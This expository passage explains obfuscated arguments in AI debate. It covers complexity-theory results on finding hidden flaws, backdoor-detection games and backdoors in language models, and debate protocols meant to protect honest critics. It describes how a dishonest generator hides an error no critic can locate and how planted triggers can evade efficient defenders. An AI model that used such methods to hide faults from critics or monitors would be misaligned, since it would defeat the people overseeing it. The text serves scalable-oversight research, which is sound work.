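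Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters are all-powerful. They leave open whether the small number of bits is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power or cannot inspect how the judge works.

The message that exposes a flaw is always short. For example, four digits are enough to name one leaf out of 10,000. The critic uses its computation to work out which leaf to name, and Debate Query Complexity doesn't count that work.

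### Problems that always have a solution

A critic that knows an argument contains a flaw is looking for something that exists and that it would recognise at once. Complexity theorists call such tasks total search problems, and write TFNP for the class that contains them. Every input to such a problem has at least one solution, and a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one may still be slow. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), factoring becomes a total search problem if one treats primes and composites separately, so that every number has a solution of some kind.

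Goldberg and Papadimitriou's *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions* (2018) gives factoring as an example of a problem that always has a solution but that researchers believe is hard to solve. Another is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

Total search problems are probably easier than the hardest problems in NP because a solution always exists, though they still seem too hard to solve quickly. One of the hardest problems in NP is deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. If one could translate it into a total search problem, every formula would lead to a solution, including formulas that no assignment satisfies. For those formulas, the solution would be a short certificate that no satisfying assignment exists, and few theorists believe that such certificates exist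 in general.

Theorists sort these problems by why a solution must exist. One reason is the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Another is that a walk must eventually stop if it only goes downhill, though it may pass through exponentially many places first. Problems whose solutions must exist for the second reason form the class PLS, which stands for polynomial local search.

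Goldberg and Papadimitriou describe a total search problem, Wrong Proof, that comes close to a critic's situation. The input is a short program that prints any requested line of a formal proof with up to 2ⁿ lines. Each line is short and cites the earlier lines it is supposed to follow from, so anyone can check a single line quickly. The proof reaches a contradiction, and the logic is consistent, so at least one line must be invalid. The task is to find one. A computer that checked a billion lines a second would need about 40 trillion years to check every line of a proof with 2¹⁰⁰ lines.

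They also show how to build such proofs, using a method much like the recipe for an obfuscated argument. Suppose a program puts each of 2ⁿ numbers into one of 2ⁿ − 1 boxes. By the pigeonhole principle, two numbers must share a box. The first part of the enormous proof establishes this correctly, without identifying the two numbers. The second part claims to prove that no two numbers share a box, by going through every pair and asserting that its members are in different boxes. The two parts contradict each other. The only invalid lines concern pairs that do share a box, so anyone who finds an invalid line has also found such a pair. Whoever constructs the proof doesn't need to know where the invalid line is, because the same kind of sentence is written for every pair. The two-line argument about 91 works the same way on a tiny scale.

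Goldberg and Papadimitriou use similar constructions to show that Wrong Proof is at least as hard as every problem in five well-studied families within TFNP, including PLS and the family that contains the search for Nash equilibria. They note that factoring also reduces to Wrong Proof. So a method that always found the bad line quickly could also be used to find Nash equilibria and factor large numbers quickly, and researchers have spent decades looking for fast ways to do both.

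If a proof is written out in full, finding the wrong step takes only polynomial time for any proof system, according to *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026), because a computer can check the steps one after another. The bad line in Wrong Proof is hard to find only because the proof has exponentially many lines, which are represented by a short program.

How hard the search can get also depends on the rules of the logic. *How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP* (2024) defines a version for Frege proofs, which are close to the propositional logic in textbooks. The input is a supposed proof of a contradiction, and a solution is any place where the proof breaks the rules. *The NP Search Problems of Frege and Extended Frege Proofs* (Beckmann and Buss, 2017) studies this version alongside one for extended Frege proofs, which may also introduce abbreviations for long formulas. According to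 Goldberg and Papadimitriou, each search is as hard as any total search problem that a matching formal theory can prove always has a solution. The theory for extended Frege proofs is the stronger of the two.

Goldberg and Papadimitriou also mention a result by Komargodski and colleagues implying that a searcher with unlimited computing would need to look at a fairly small number of lines, proportional to the length of the program that prints them. So for this kind of proof, a critic runs out of computing long before it runs out of chances to look, whereas with a black-box judge it runs out of chances to look first.

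### Proofs that are too short to be right

The length of a proof is sometimes enough to show that it is wrong. In resolution, a simple proof system, every line is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Essentially the only rule lets one conclude "the sprinkler is on or the road is wet" from "it is raining or the sprinkler is on" and "it is not raining or the road is wet". In 1985 Armin Haken showed that any resolution proof that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes without sharing must have exponentially many lines. Any shorter purported proof must therefore contain an invalid step, even though the statement it claims to prove is true.

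Li, Li and Ren (2024), in *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds*, study how hard it is to find that step. Every theorem of the form "no proof of this statement is shorter than s" has what they call a refuter problem, which is to find an invalid step in a supposed proof shorter than s. The proof may be exponentially long, but the searcher can look up any line, and a method counts as efficient if it reads only a tiny part of the proof. They wanted to know what kind of reasoning it takes to prove that proofs must be long, and were not studying debate.

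Their answer combines a random choice with a downhill walk. For the pigeonhole principle, the search runs roughly as follows:

1. Assign some of the pigeons to holes at random. This simplifies many lines and leaves a supposed proof of the same principle for fewer pigeons. With a probability of at least one half, every line that remains is short in a suitable sense.
2. A separate theorem states that no proof made up only of short lines can establish the principle. So the simplified proof contains an invalid step.
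3. Find that step by a downhill walk, and trace it back to the original proof.

Li, Li and Ren show that, for the pigeonhole principle and several other well-known families of statements, finding the flaw in a too-short proof is no harder than a downhill walk with a random choice added. They also show that the search is at least that hard for every statement that resolution can prove only at great length. So no method that works on all too-short proofs can avoid the walk unless there is a general shortcut for downhill walks, and nobody has found one.

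The search for a flaw is easiest to follow in Wrong Proof for resolution, where the critic must find an invalid step in a proof. Suppose the critic knows a situation in which all the premises are true but the last line is false. If a line is false, either the step that produced it is invalid or one of the lines it cites is false. The critic moves to a false cited line and repeats. Since the premises are true, this must end at an invalid step. Each move takes almost no time, because the critic can check directly whether a line is true in the situation it knows. But each line may cite the one just before it, so the search can take exponentially many moves.

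An honest critic in a debate goes down a decomposition tree in the same way, from a false claim to a false subclaim. The path is short but the choices are hard, whereas in resolution the path may be extremely long even though the choices are easy. Repeatedly halving a long computation makes the path short, but the critic then has to know the state at each midpoint, which it could otherwise learn only by following the computation to that point.

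### From formal proofs to ordinary arguments

Of these problems, Wrong Proof is the most directly relevant to obfuscated arguments. A critic may know that a proof contains an invalid line and be able to check any line quickly, yet have no feasible way to find the invalid one, under the standard assumption that problems such as factoring are hard. If P equals NP, every search of this kind is easy. A generator that can expand any part of its argument on request, without having written out the whole argument, is much like the short program that prints the proof's lines.

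Refuter problems are a looser comparison, because the critic rejects a proof of a true statement for being too short, whereas an obfuscated argument is long and its conclusion is false. Li, Li and Ren consider refuter problems fundamentally different from Wrong Proof, because the error must exist for a different reason. In Wrong Proof, the soundness of the logic is enough to guarantee an error, but in a refuter problem the guarantee requires a hard theorem about the length of proofs. An everyday equivalent of a refuter problem would be an expert who rightly refuses to believe a two-page solution to a famous problem but can't point to the mistake.

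No such theorem covers ordinary reasoning. Frege and extended Frege proofs are much closer to how people argue than resolution is, but nobody has proved strong lower bounds on their length. Li, Li and Ren can therefore only speculate about how hard it would be to find the errors in short proofs of that kind. They suspect that this difficulty may partly explain why the bounds are so hard to prove.

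In all of these settings, a fixed rule determines whether a line is valid. In a real debate, a judge evaluates the leaves and may be unsure or mistaken. Some lines in the physics debates were 96 or 99 per cent likely to be true, and formal proofs contain no lines of that kind.

The hardness results also concern the worst case. They show that a method able to find the flaw in every such proof would solve other problems that look intractable, but they don't show how hard it is to find the flaw in a typical argument. Hard cases need not be rare. Goldberg and Papadimitriou cite a proof by Hubáček and colleagues that NP problems that are hard on average give rise to total search problems that are also hard on average. But theorists construct those problems deliberately. A model trained to win debates about physics or software would have to come across similar problems in its own subject, and complexity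 theory can't predict whether it would.

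## Can a computer program hide a fault in the same way?

Like a conjunctive argument, a program can be wrong because of one bad line among thousands. But anyone can run a program, which isn't true of an argument about physics, so a reviewer who has an input that produces the wrong output can usually win the dispute.

### From a whole program to one version number

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a code review as an example. The critic narrows the dispute from a whole pull request (a proposed code change) to one function on a certain input, then to one step of that function's execution trace, and finally to a version number that the judge can look up.

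This all depends on the critic first naming an input. Without an input, the generator has no trace to write out, so the critic has no step to dispute. The critic could still name a suspicious function, but the generator could reply by tracing that function on an input for which it works.

A reviewer can have excellent reasons to think a program is wrong and still have no such input. Suppose a change adds a function that gives every file a fingerprint of 256 bits, and the documentation promises that different files always get different fingerprints. There are 2²⁶⁴ possible files of 33 bytes and only 2²⁵⁶ fingerprints, so the promise is false. On average, 256 files of that length share each fingerprint. But cryptographers design such functions so that nobody can feasibly find two files that match. Neither the reviewer nor the author of the function can produce a pair. (This particular fault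 is harmless for the same reason that it is hard to find.)

More often, the reviewer's reasons are weaker. The code may handle dates differently in each of five places, and in the reviewer's experience code like that usually has a bug. As in the physics debates, a judge can't easily distinguish this reviewer from one who is bluffing.

### Searching for an input that fails

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program computes squares, it could also be used to tell whether any program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing had shown no program can do. To test a program this way, one would write a new program that runs the old one on that input and then returns the square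 of whatever number the new program was given. The new program computes squares exactly when the old one stops.

Rice's theorem, which concerns all programs with no limit on time or memory, isn't the main obstacle for a reviewer. If a program gives a wrong answer on some input, and the reviewer can recognise wrong answers, the reviewer will eventually find one by running the program on the first input for one second, then on the first two inputs for two seconds each, and so on. The theorem rules out a general method that would also recognise when there are no wrong answers to find.

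A program that takes inputs of a fixed size and must finish within a fixed number of steps has only finitely many possible inputs, so the question is how much computation the search takes. One can write such a program as a circuit. *Efficient Parallel Algorithm for Decomposing Hard CircuitSAT Instances* (Kondratiev, Gribanova and Semenov, 2026) describes how chip designers check that two circuits do the same thing. They feed both circuits the same input and add gates that output 1 if any of the results differ. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an input that makes these gates output 1. If it finds one, the circuits differ on that input, and if it proves that there is none, the circuits agree on every input.

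Anyone can check a failing input quickly by running both circuits, so this search belongs to NP, and it is as hard as any search in NP. Knowing that a fault exists doesn't generally make it easier to find, even though factoring and other problems that always have a solution are probably easier than the hardest searches in NP. Suppose a method always found a failing input within n³ steps if there was one. One could run it on any two circuits for n³ steps, and if it produced no input on which they differ, the circuits would be equivalent. The method would therefore settle every question of this kind, including those where nobody knew the answer in advance. A reviewer does better only if the reason for believing in the fault also gives some clue to its location.

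### One bad value in 18 quintillion

Suppose a function takes one 64-bit number and is correct on every value except one. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 18 quintillion. A million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of including the bad value. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would have one chance in 213,000 of finding it in a day, and would need about 585 years to try every value.

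A thousand such computers would finish in seven months, so a determined organisation could find this fault. A training run that needs verdicts on many thousands of programs could not use nearly that much computing time on each. If the function took two 64-bit numbers and failed on a single pair, the thousand computers would need 18 quintillion times as long.

Reading the code may still reveal the fault at once, for example if line 12 compares the input with one particular number and then does something odd. *ROSA* (2025) describes a tool that looks for such faults by running a program on many automatically varied inputs. It mentions hidden features that people have inserted into the widely used open-source programs PHP, ProFTPD, vsFTPd and xz. Any such list leaves out faults that nobody has found. Some hidden features are accidental, such as debugging access that someone forgot to remove.

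### A game between attacker and defender

Researchers call a deliberately planted fault a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game to study when a defender can recognise a trigger. (Christiano had earlier worked with Barnes on the debate experiments.) The game uses functions that answer yes or no:

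1. The attacker chooses an original function from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a replacement from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ from it on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the replacement with the trigger, each with probability one half. The defender can read the function in full and must work out which case it is.

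A class is defendable if some defender can win almost every time when ε is small enough. Compared with a code reviewer, the defender has the advantage of being given the suspect input along with the function, but the disadvantage of having no specification that gives the right answer.

The attacker has to choose the original function before learning the trigger. Otherwise defence could be impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose every function in the class answers yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose an original that answers yes there and a replacement that answers yes somewhere else. Either way, the defender would see a function that answers yes on one random input, and would be given an unrelated input. Under the actual rules, the original almost always answers no on the trigger, so the replacement has to answer yes there, and the defender only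 has to run the function on the input it was given.

A defender with unlimited computing power can check for a backdoor by relearning the function. It collects the function's answers on random inputs, predicts from these alone what the answer on the suspect input should be, then repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Even a backdoored function agrees with the original almost everywhere, so the vote usually gives the original's answer. If the function being checked gives a different answer on the suspect input, the defender reports a backdoor.

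The defender's chance of losing depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Christiano and colleagues prove that, when both sides play optimally, this chance is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, until it reaches one half. For a dimension of 10 and an ε of one in a million, a defender using their method draws about 200,000 samples for each vote and, with enough votes, loses less than once in 6,000 games.

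The general method takes exponential time, but the defence is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Some classes can be defended efficiently even though they cannot be learned efficiently, at least in an idealised model in which programs can consult a source of random answers. One example is a class of functions whose answers look random, so that nobody can learn them from examples, and each of which can have an exception written into its description. The defender only has to read the description and check whether the suspect input is the exception, as the reviewer did with line 12.

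Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree looks at one bit of the input at a time, branches left or right, and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check the leaf's depth. Suppose the replacement differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees gets a changed answer, so the two paths together must test at least 60 bits, and one of them must be at least 30 steps long. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends a random input that deep less than one time in a million. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the replacement, and the defender rejects any input that goes that deep.

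This defence uses the way the function computes its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope similar defences exist for other classes. They also give a warning example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input. On a random input, each possible pattern of values at any gate occurs with probability at least one in eight, so no single gate looks unusual. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the exception.

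If certain well-studied cryptographic tools exist, general circuits of polynomial size have no efficient defence, and planted faults in them can be undetectable to any efficient examiner. It is unclear whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

A code reviewer who has the failing input and a specification can still run the program and see that the output is wrong. The defender in the game loses because it has no independent way to get the right answer. Someone checking a trained model is often in the same position, since the model's owner uses it because no simple rule gives the answers.

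The attacker in the game also knows where the fault is, but someone who makes an obfuscated argument does not. Questioning the attacker or examining how it built the function could therefore reveal the trigger. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to hide a fault cryptographically, but they find it much more plausible that training would produce a model too complicated for people to understand. They add that a defender who could examine the whole training process might have enough information to find the trigger even then.

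Other results concern how hard the search can be in the worst case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether a common type of neural network has a trigger is even harder than comparing two networks, if the trigger's values come from a fixed finite set. A trigger here is a pattern that produces the attacker's output on every input containing it, so checking even one candidate means ruling out exceptions among all those inputs. Wurm notes that neither this result nor the cryptographic one implies the other. A problem that is hard in the worst case may have many easy instances, while the cryptographic result concerns faults deliberately made hard to detect.

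### Removing a fault without finding it

For some tasks, one can get the right answer from a faulty program without knowing where the fault is. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. Suppose n is 100 and the program is wrong on a random 15 per cent of sums. To find 37 + 45 without running the program on that sum, one picks a random number, say 80, and runs the program on 37 + 80, which gives 17, and on 45 − 80, which gives 65. One then runs it on 17 + 65, which gives 82. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

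The method works because every addition is equivalent to many other additions. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to machine-learning models when the true answers come close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. The attacker may choose the trigger, but not the true answers. The method aims for answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer on every input. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes these techniques as a defence against tiny changes to a very well-behaved classifier. Most software has no known structure of this kind, so you can't, for example, work out one employee's tax by running a payroll program on random other employees.

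Whether a fault can be hidden also depends on how it got into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If those examples teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a working detector the same way. The attack fails if the trigger is too hard to learn. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who edits the model's weights directly. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which a reviewer without a failing input does not.

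### Is ordinary code easier?

The hardness results concern the worst programs in a class, or programs deliberately made hard to check. Most bugs are easier to find. A bug that shows up on one input in 1,000 has about one chance in 22,000 of going undetected in 10,000 random tests. Programmers also divide code into small functions, often with tests and specifications for each, so a reviewer can look for failing inputs one function at a time.

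Experience with SAT solvers partly supports this view. According to Kondratiev and colleagues, solvers do well on many industrial problems with tens or hundreds of thousands of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete. But they fail on fairly small circuits for multiplying or sorting numbers, and nobody can predict how long they will take on these circuits.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how solving time grew on 766 families of hardware-checking problems from a standard benchmark. Each family consists of the same question about one design, over 1 step, 2 steps and so on up to 100. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, polynomially but faster than linearly in 268, and exponentially in 148, or about one in five. The other 17 fitted no category. The team had switched off several of the solver's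 usual features, so a solver in normal use might do better. The exponential families did not look obviously different in form from the others. Scrambling some of the easy problems without changing their meaning made the solver slower.

Better tools can sometimes help. In a small test in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a baseline solver settled one of four circuit comparisons. Specialised solvers settled three, two or none, depending on the required proof format. A failed search may therefore only show that the critic used the wrong tool.

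The claim that ordinary code has helpful structure applies mostly to code that people wrote for other people to read. But a generator trained to get its programs past a critic loses reward for bugs the critic finds, so the bugs that remain will tend to be those the critic misses, even if the generator never intends to hide anything. If the generator also writes the tests, they may miss the same inputs. A specification helps only as far as it covers the behaviour in dispute. Formal verification has the same limit, because it uses a computer to check a proof that the code meets its specification. Theory doesn't settle how often critics miss bugs in practice, so researchers have to measure it.

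Human reviewers seldom insist on finding a failing input themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely, and ask for more tests there. They propose a debate rule based on this practice, in which the critic gives each of the generator's claims a probability and does not have to name the false one. If the code fails in a way that neither side can readily identify, the critic can give low probabilities, and the generator can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable.

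## Can the rules of debate be changed to protect the honest side?

Under the rules Barnes and Christiano tested, an honest critic that can't tell which subclaim is false has to guess and usually loses. Researchers have since proposed several rule changes. One makes the generator write out every step so the critic can check them all. Another lets the critic test whether the generator could answer its own subclaims. A third asks the critic only how likely each subclaim is to be true.

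### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) wanted debates that an honest debater could win with about as much computing as it takes to solve the question, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. They also wanted the judge to need very few human verdicts. They call debates that do both doubly efficient.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the 2024 post that discusses this work, gives the example of a researcher who asks a model whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run a particular statistical analysis. A program can check much of this, but whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement. If following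 the instructions takes T steps in all, the debate has three moves:

1. The generator writes out all T steps. Where a step needs human judgement, it writes down what it predicts an expert would say.
2. The critic names one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one question to a person. The generator wins if the step is right, and the critic wins if it is wrong.

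An honest critic can always find a wrong step, if there is one, by following the instructions itself and comparing results. The first step where the results differ is the wrong one. If the instructions take T steps, each debater needs at most a constant multiple of T log T steps of computing, and the number of questions to people doesn't grow with T.

Obfuscated arguments fail under these rules. To argue that 91 is prime, the generator would have to write one line for each possible divisor from 2 to 9, and the critic would find the false line with eight divisions. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime, the generator would have to write about 10³⁰⁸ lines, so it could never finish its first move.

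People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the main theorem covers judgements that vary at random. The generator states a probability for each judgement, and the two debaters jointly toss a coin weighted by that probability to choose the answer that goes into the transcript. The critic can dispute one of the probabilities, and the judge then asks people that question several times to check whether the generator's figure was close enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote this theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

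The design needs two competing debaters. The classical theorems that let one powerful prover convince a weak checker fail when a program can consult a judge but not inspect how the judge works. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless looks for doubly efficient proofs with a single prover. According to Li and colleagues, recent single-prover methods of this type work if the result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong, or if the human answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

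The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that a person must be able to judge every one of the T steps. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes code. It would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

The model's own reasoning may be far shorter than that. It may recognise a badly designed study immediately because it has seen thousands of them, while an argument that a layperson could check might have to go through many of those studies. Some checkable version probably exists, because human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists generally assume that one kind of computer can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown may still be enormous. In the 2024 post's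 extreme example, T is the hundredth power of the number of steps the model took, so a model that took ten steps would have to write out 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

### How recursion brings the problem back

An obvious remedy is to let the generator write out its own short reasoning and unpack only the step that the critic disputes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* studies this idea using a model with two oracles, which are sources of answers that a program can consult in a single step without seeing how the answers were produced. The oracle H stands for human judgement, and D stands for everything the debaters have learned to recognise. Either can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". D gives the same answer as H whenever H answers "yes" or "no", and it also answers some questions to which H responds "don't know". The post assumes that any answer from D can be unpacked into a longer series of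 steps that H can judge.

Imagine that the generator's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, each of which consults D, and that unpacking one of D's answers takes another 1,000 steps. The full version, which a human could judge throughout, has a million steps. A recursive debate would go as follows:

1. The generator writes out its own 1,000 steps, with D's answers.
2. The critic names one answer that it claims is wrong.
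3. The generator unpacks that answer into 1,000 steps that a human can judge.
4. The critic names one of these steps.
5. The judge checks it with at most one question to a person.

The generator has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. The gap widens with each level of unpacking. With five levels, the generator writes 5,000 steps, while the full version would have 10¹⁵.

This works only if D knows the answers in step 1. Suppose D would reply "don't know" to all 1,000 questions. The generator can still answer each one "yes" or "no" so that exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater knows which. The critic then has no basis for choosing in step 2. It can be sure of finding the error only by having all 1,000 answers unpacked, which brings the total back to a million steps.

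The argument that RSA-2048 is prime has this form. The generator divides the numbers below RSA-2048 into 1,000 intervals and writes one line for each, stating that the interval contains no factor. At most two of the 1,000 lines are false, and D can't identify them.

### Testing whether the generator knows

Besides giving one wrong answer, the generator in this debate has claimed to know 1,000 answers that it doesn't know. The second half of the 2024 post looks for rules that would let the critic prove this. Instead of naming a step, the critic may make up a related question for which it has planted an answer in advance. The debate then continues as follows:

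1. The critic puts the planted question to a fresh copy of the generator, which has not seen the debate.
2. If the copy fails to answer, the critic may continue the debate on the planted question, where it knows the answer and the generator doesn't.
3. If the copy answers, the critic has to go back and name a step in the original transcript.

A generator that really can answer questions of this kind loses nothing by the challenge.

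For factoring, the critic can choose two large secret primes, multiply them, and ask the fresh copy about the factors of the product. The critic knows the factors because it chose them, but the copy would have to factor the number to find them.

For this to work in general, the critic must be able to produce planted questions that the generator can't tell from the questions that arise in real debates. If the critic always picked primes that were unusually close together, for example, the generator could learn to spot such numbers, admit ignorance about them, and still claim to know about the real one.

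The post uses two puzzles to show how a small change can make planting impossible. Both use a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output. In the first puzzle, the solver receives a number x and has to find a number w such that hashing x and w together gives a fixed value, such as all zeros. The critic can't plant an answer, because it would have to find a pair of numbers that hashes to that value, which is infeasible.

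In the second puzzle, the solver receives x and a target value y, and has to find a w such that hashing x and w gives y. The critic can plant a solution by picking x and w at random, hashing them, and using the result as the target, which looks random to the solver. This works because the critic is free to choose the target. The same freedom lets people plant solutions in logical formulas by first deciding which statements are true and then placing the word "not" so that the formula holds.

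Assuming that every question comes up about as often as its opposite would make planting possible everywhere, but it would demand too much of an honest generator. The critic could take any question and any proposed solution, check whether the solution works, and ask the question if it does or the opposite if it doesn't, so it would always know an answer. But a question can be much easier than its opposite. It is easy to decide whether a road map has a route of at most 50 kilometres between two towns that passes through no town twice. Deciding whether there is such a route of more than 50 kilometres is at least as hard as any problem in NP. An honest generator that answered every question about short routes would fail the critic's challenges about long ones.

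A reader of the post asked why the fresh copy of the generator couldn't answer "I don't know". The reply was that the critic would need to show that the planted questions were about as hard as the real ones, so that repeated "don't know" answers would count as evidence. Nobody knew how to make this precise in a useful way. It would be even harder outside mathematics. In a debate about icebergs, the critic would have to invent a claim about icebergs that it could settle but the generator could not, and that looked just like the claims in the real debate. The reply included a promise of a different protocol with better properties, and *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented one the following year.

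### Answering with probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives probabilities instead of having to say where the flaw is. The generator then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the critic wins.

A generator might defend a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The critic gives the main claim a probability of 0. For the subclaims, it gives a joint estimate, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false answers. In this estimate, exactly one subclaim is false and each of the ten is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 0.9 probability of being true.

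The generator has to pick a subclaim and say whether the critic's estimate, here 0.9, is too low or too high. If it says too low, it earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. A random pick is true nine times in ten, so the generator earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 on average. If it says too high, it also earns nothing on average.

Giving each subclaim 0.9 independently would not have worked. The chance that all ten are true would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, but the critic has said that the probability of the main claim is 0. The generator could reply that 0 is too low by the critic's own figures and gain about 0.35. Giving each subclaim 0.5 would reduce the chance that all ten are true to about 0.001, but the generator could then pick any subclaim, say that 0.5 is too low, and gain 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. The joint estimate avoids both losses because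 it makes the main claim certainly false while giving each subclaim the right odds.

If the generator splits the chosen subclaim into ten in the same way, the critic estimates a 90 per cent chance that all ten new subclaims are true and a 10 per cent chance that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. The critic therefore gives each new subclaim a 0.99 probability of being true. Of the 100 subclaims at this level, 99 are true, so a random pick again earns the generator nothing on average.

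### The rewards in each round

In the full rules, whatever one side earns, the other side loses. The rewards grow from round to round by a factor ρ, the sensitivity of the argument. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most some small amount ε, the probability of the conclusion can be off by at most ρ times ε. For an argument with two levels of splitting and ρ = 4, the weights are 1/64 at the start, 1/16 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and 1 for the judge's verdict. The debate goes as follows:

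1. The generator answers the question "yes" or "no", and the critic gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no". If it matches the generator's answer, the generator earns the starting reward of 1/64.
2. The generator says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
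3. The critic gives its joint estimate for the subclaims. A random draw from this estimate makes each subclaim true or false, and a rule that both sides accepted in advance turns the result into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. If the generator said "too low", it earns the verdict minus the critic's earlier probability, times the weight of the round. If it said "too high", it earns the opposite amount, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing.
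5. The generator picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the next round begins.
6. At a leaf, the human judge's verdict replaces the random draw. The generator has to state what the leaf contains without any knowledge of the debate so far, so that it cannot change its story to suit the dispute.

Completeness guarantees that a generator arguing for the truth can win, provided it knows the right answer to every subclaim it raises and its argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ. If the critic is also honest, the random draw at the start always matches the generator's answer, so the generator earns 1/64 and nothing after that.

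Now suppose that the answer is "yes", but a dishonest critic gives it a probability of only 0.5. The draw at the start matches half the time, which saves the critic 0.008 on average. The generator says that 0.5 is too low, and the critic has three choices:

- It can give honest estimates for the subclaims. The verdict is then 1, and the critic loses 0.5 × 1/16, or 0.031.
- It can choose estimates that still give the main claim 0.5. Since ρ is 4, at least one subclaim must then be off by 0.125. The generator picks that subclaim. If the critic becomes honest in the second round, it loses 0.125 × 1/4, again 0.031.
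- It can keep lying to the end. The generator then reaches a leaf where the critic is off by at least 0.031, the judge rules that the leaf is true, and the critic loses at least that much.

In each case the critic loses about four times what it saved. The critic cannot avoid this loss by lying more subtly, because the weights rise as fast as its errors can shrink.

Soundness guarantees that a critic can beat a generator arguing for a falsehood. For every generator strategy, some critic keeps the generator's average reward below p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions the generator answers correctly and η is a small margin. In the example, a generator that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly earns at most 0.7/64 + η, compared with 1/64 for one that is always honest. Soundness holds even if the argument is unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues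 therefore describe stability as a condition for the method to be useful, but not for it to be safe.

Together, the two guarantees mean that a generator trying to maximise its reward should answer nearly every question correctly. For instance, suppose each of the two conditions for completeness fails on at most 1 per cent of questions. Suppose also that η, and the amount by which each player falls short of its best play, are each below 1 per cent of the honest reward. The proof then guarantees that the generator answers fewer than 5 per cent of questions incorrectly.

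### What the critic needs

Soundness requires the critic to give probabilities that the generator can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof constructs such a critic from the generator itself. It starts with a critic that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, then searches for a test, made out of calls to the generator, that can distinguish the critic's estimates from the true answers. If there is one, the construction adjusts the estimates to reduce the difference and searches again. A standard theorem about this kind of gradual correction limits how many adjustments are possible before no test works.

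The resulting critic is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), and each of its gates can query the generator. Here n is the length of the question, and O means the formula omits a constant factor. The q subclaims have 2^q combinations of answers. The number of adjustments grows with the square of 2^q, and writing out the whole joint estimate adds another factor of 2^q. The factor q·n is the size of each test, and d²/η² comes from dividing the margin η among the d rounds.

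The size doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. A critic that can't factor large numbers can compete with a generator that can't either, which was impossible when the critic had to find the false interval.

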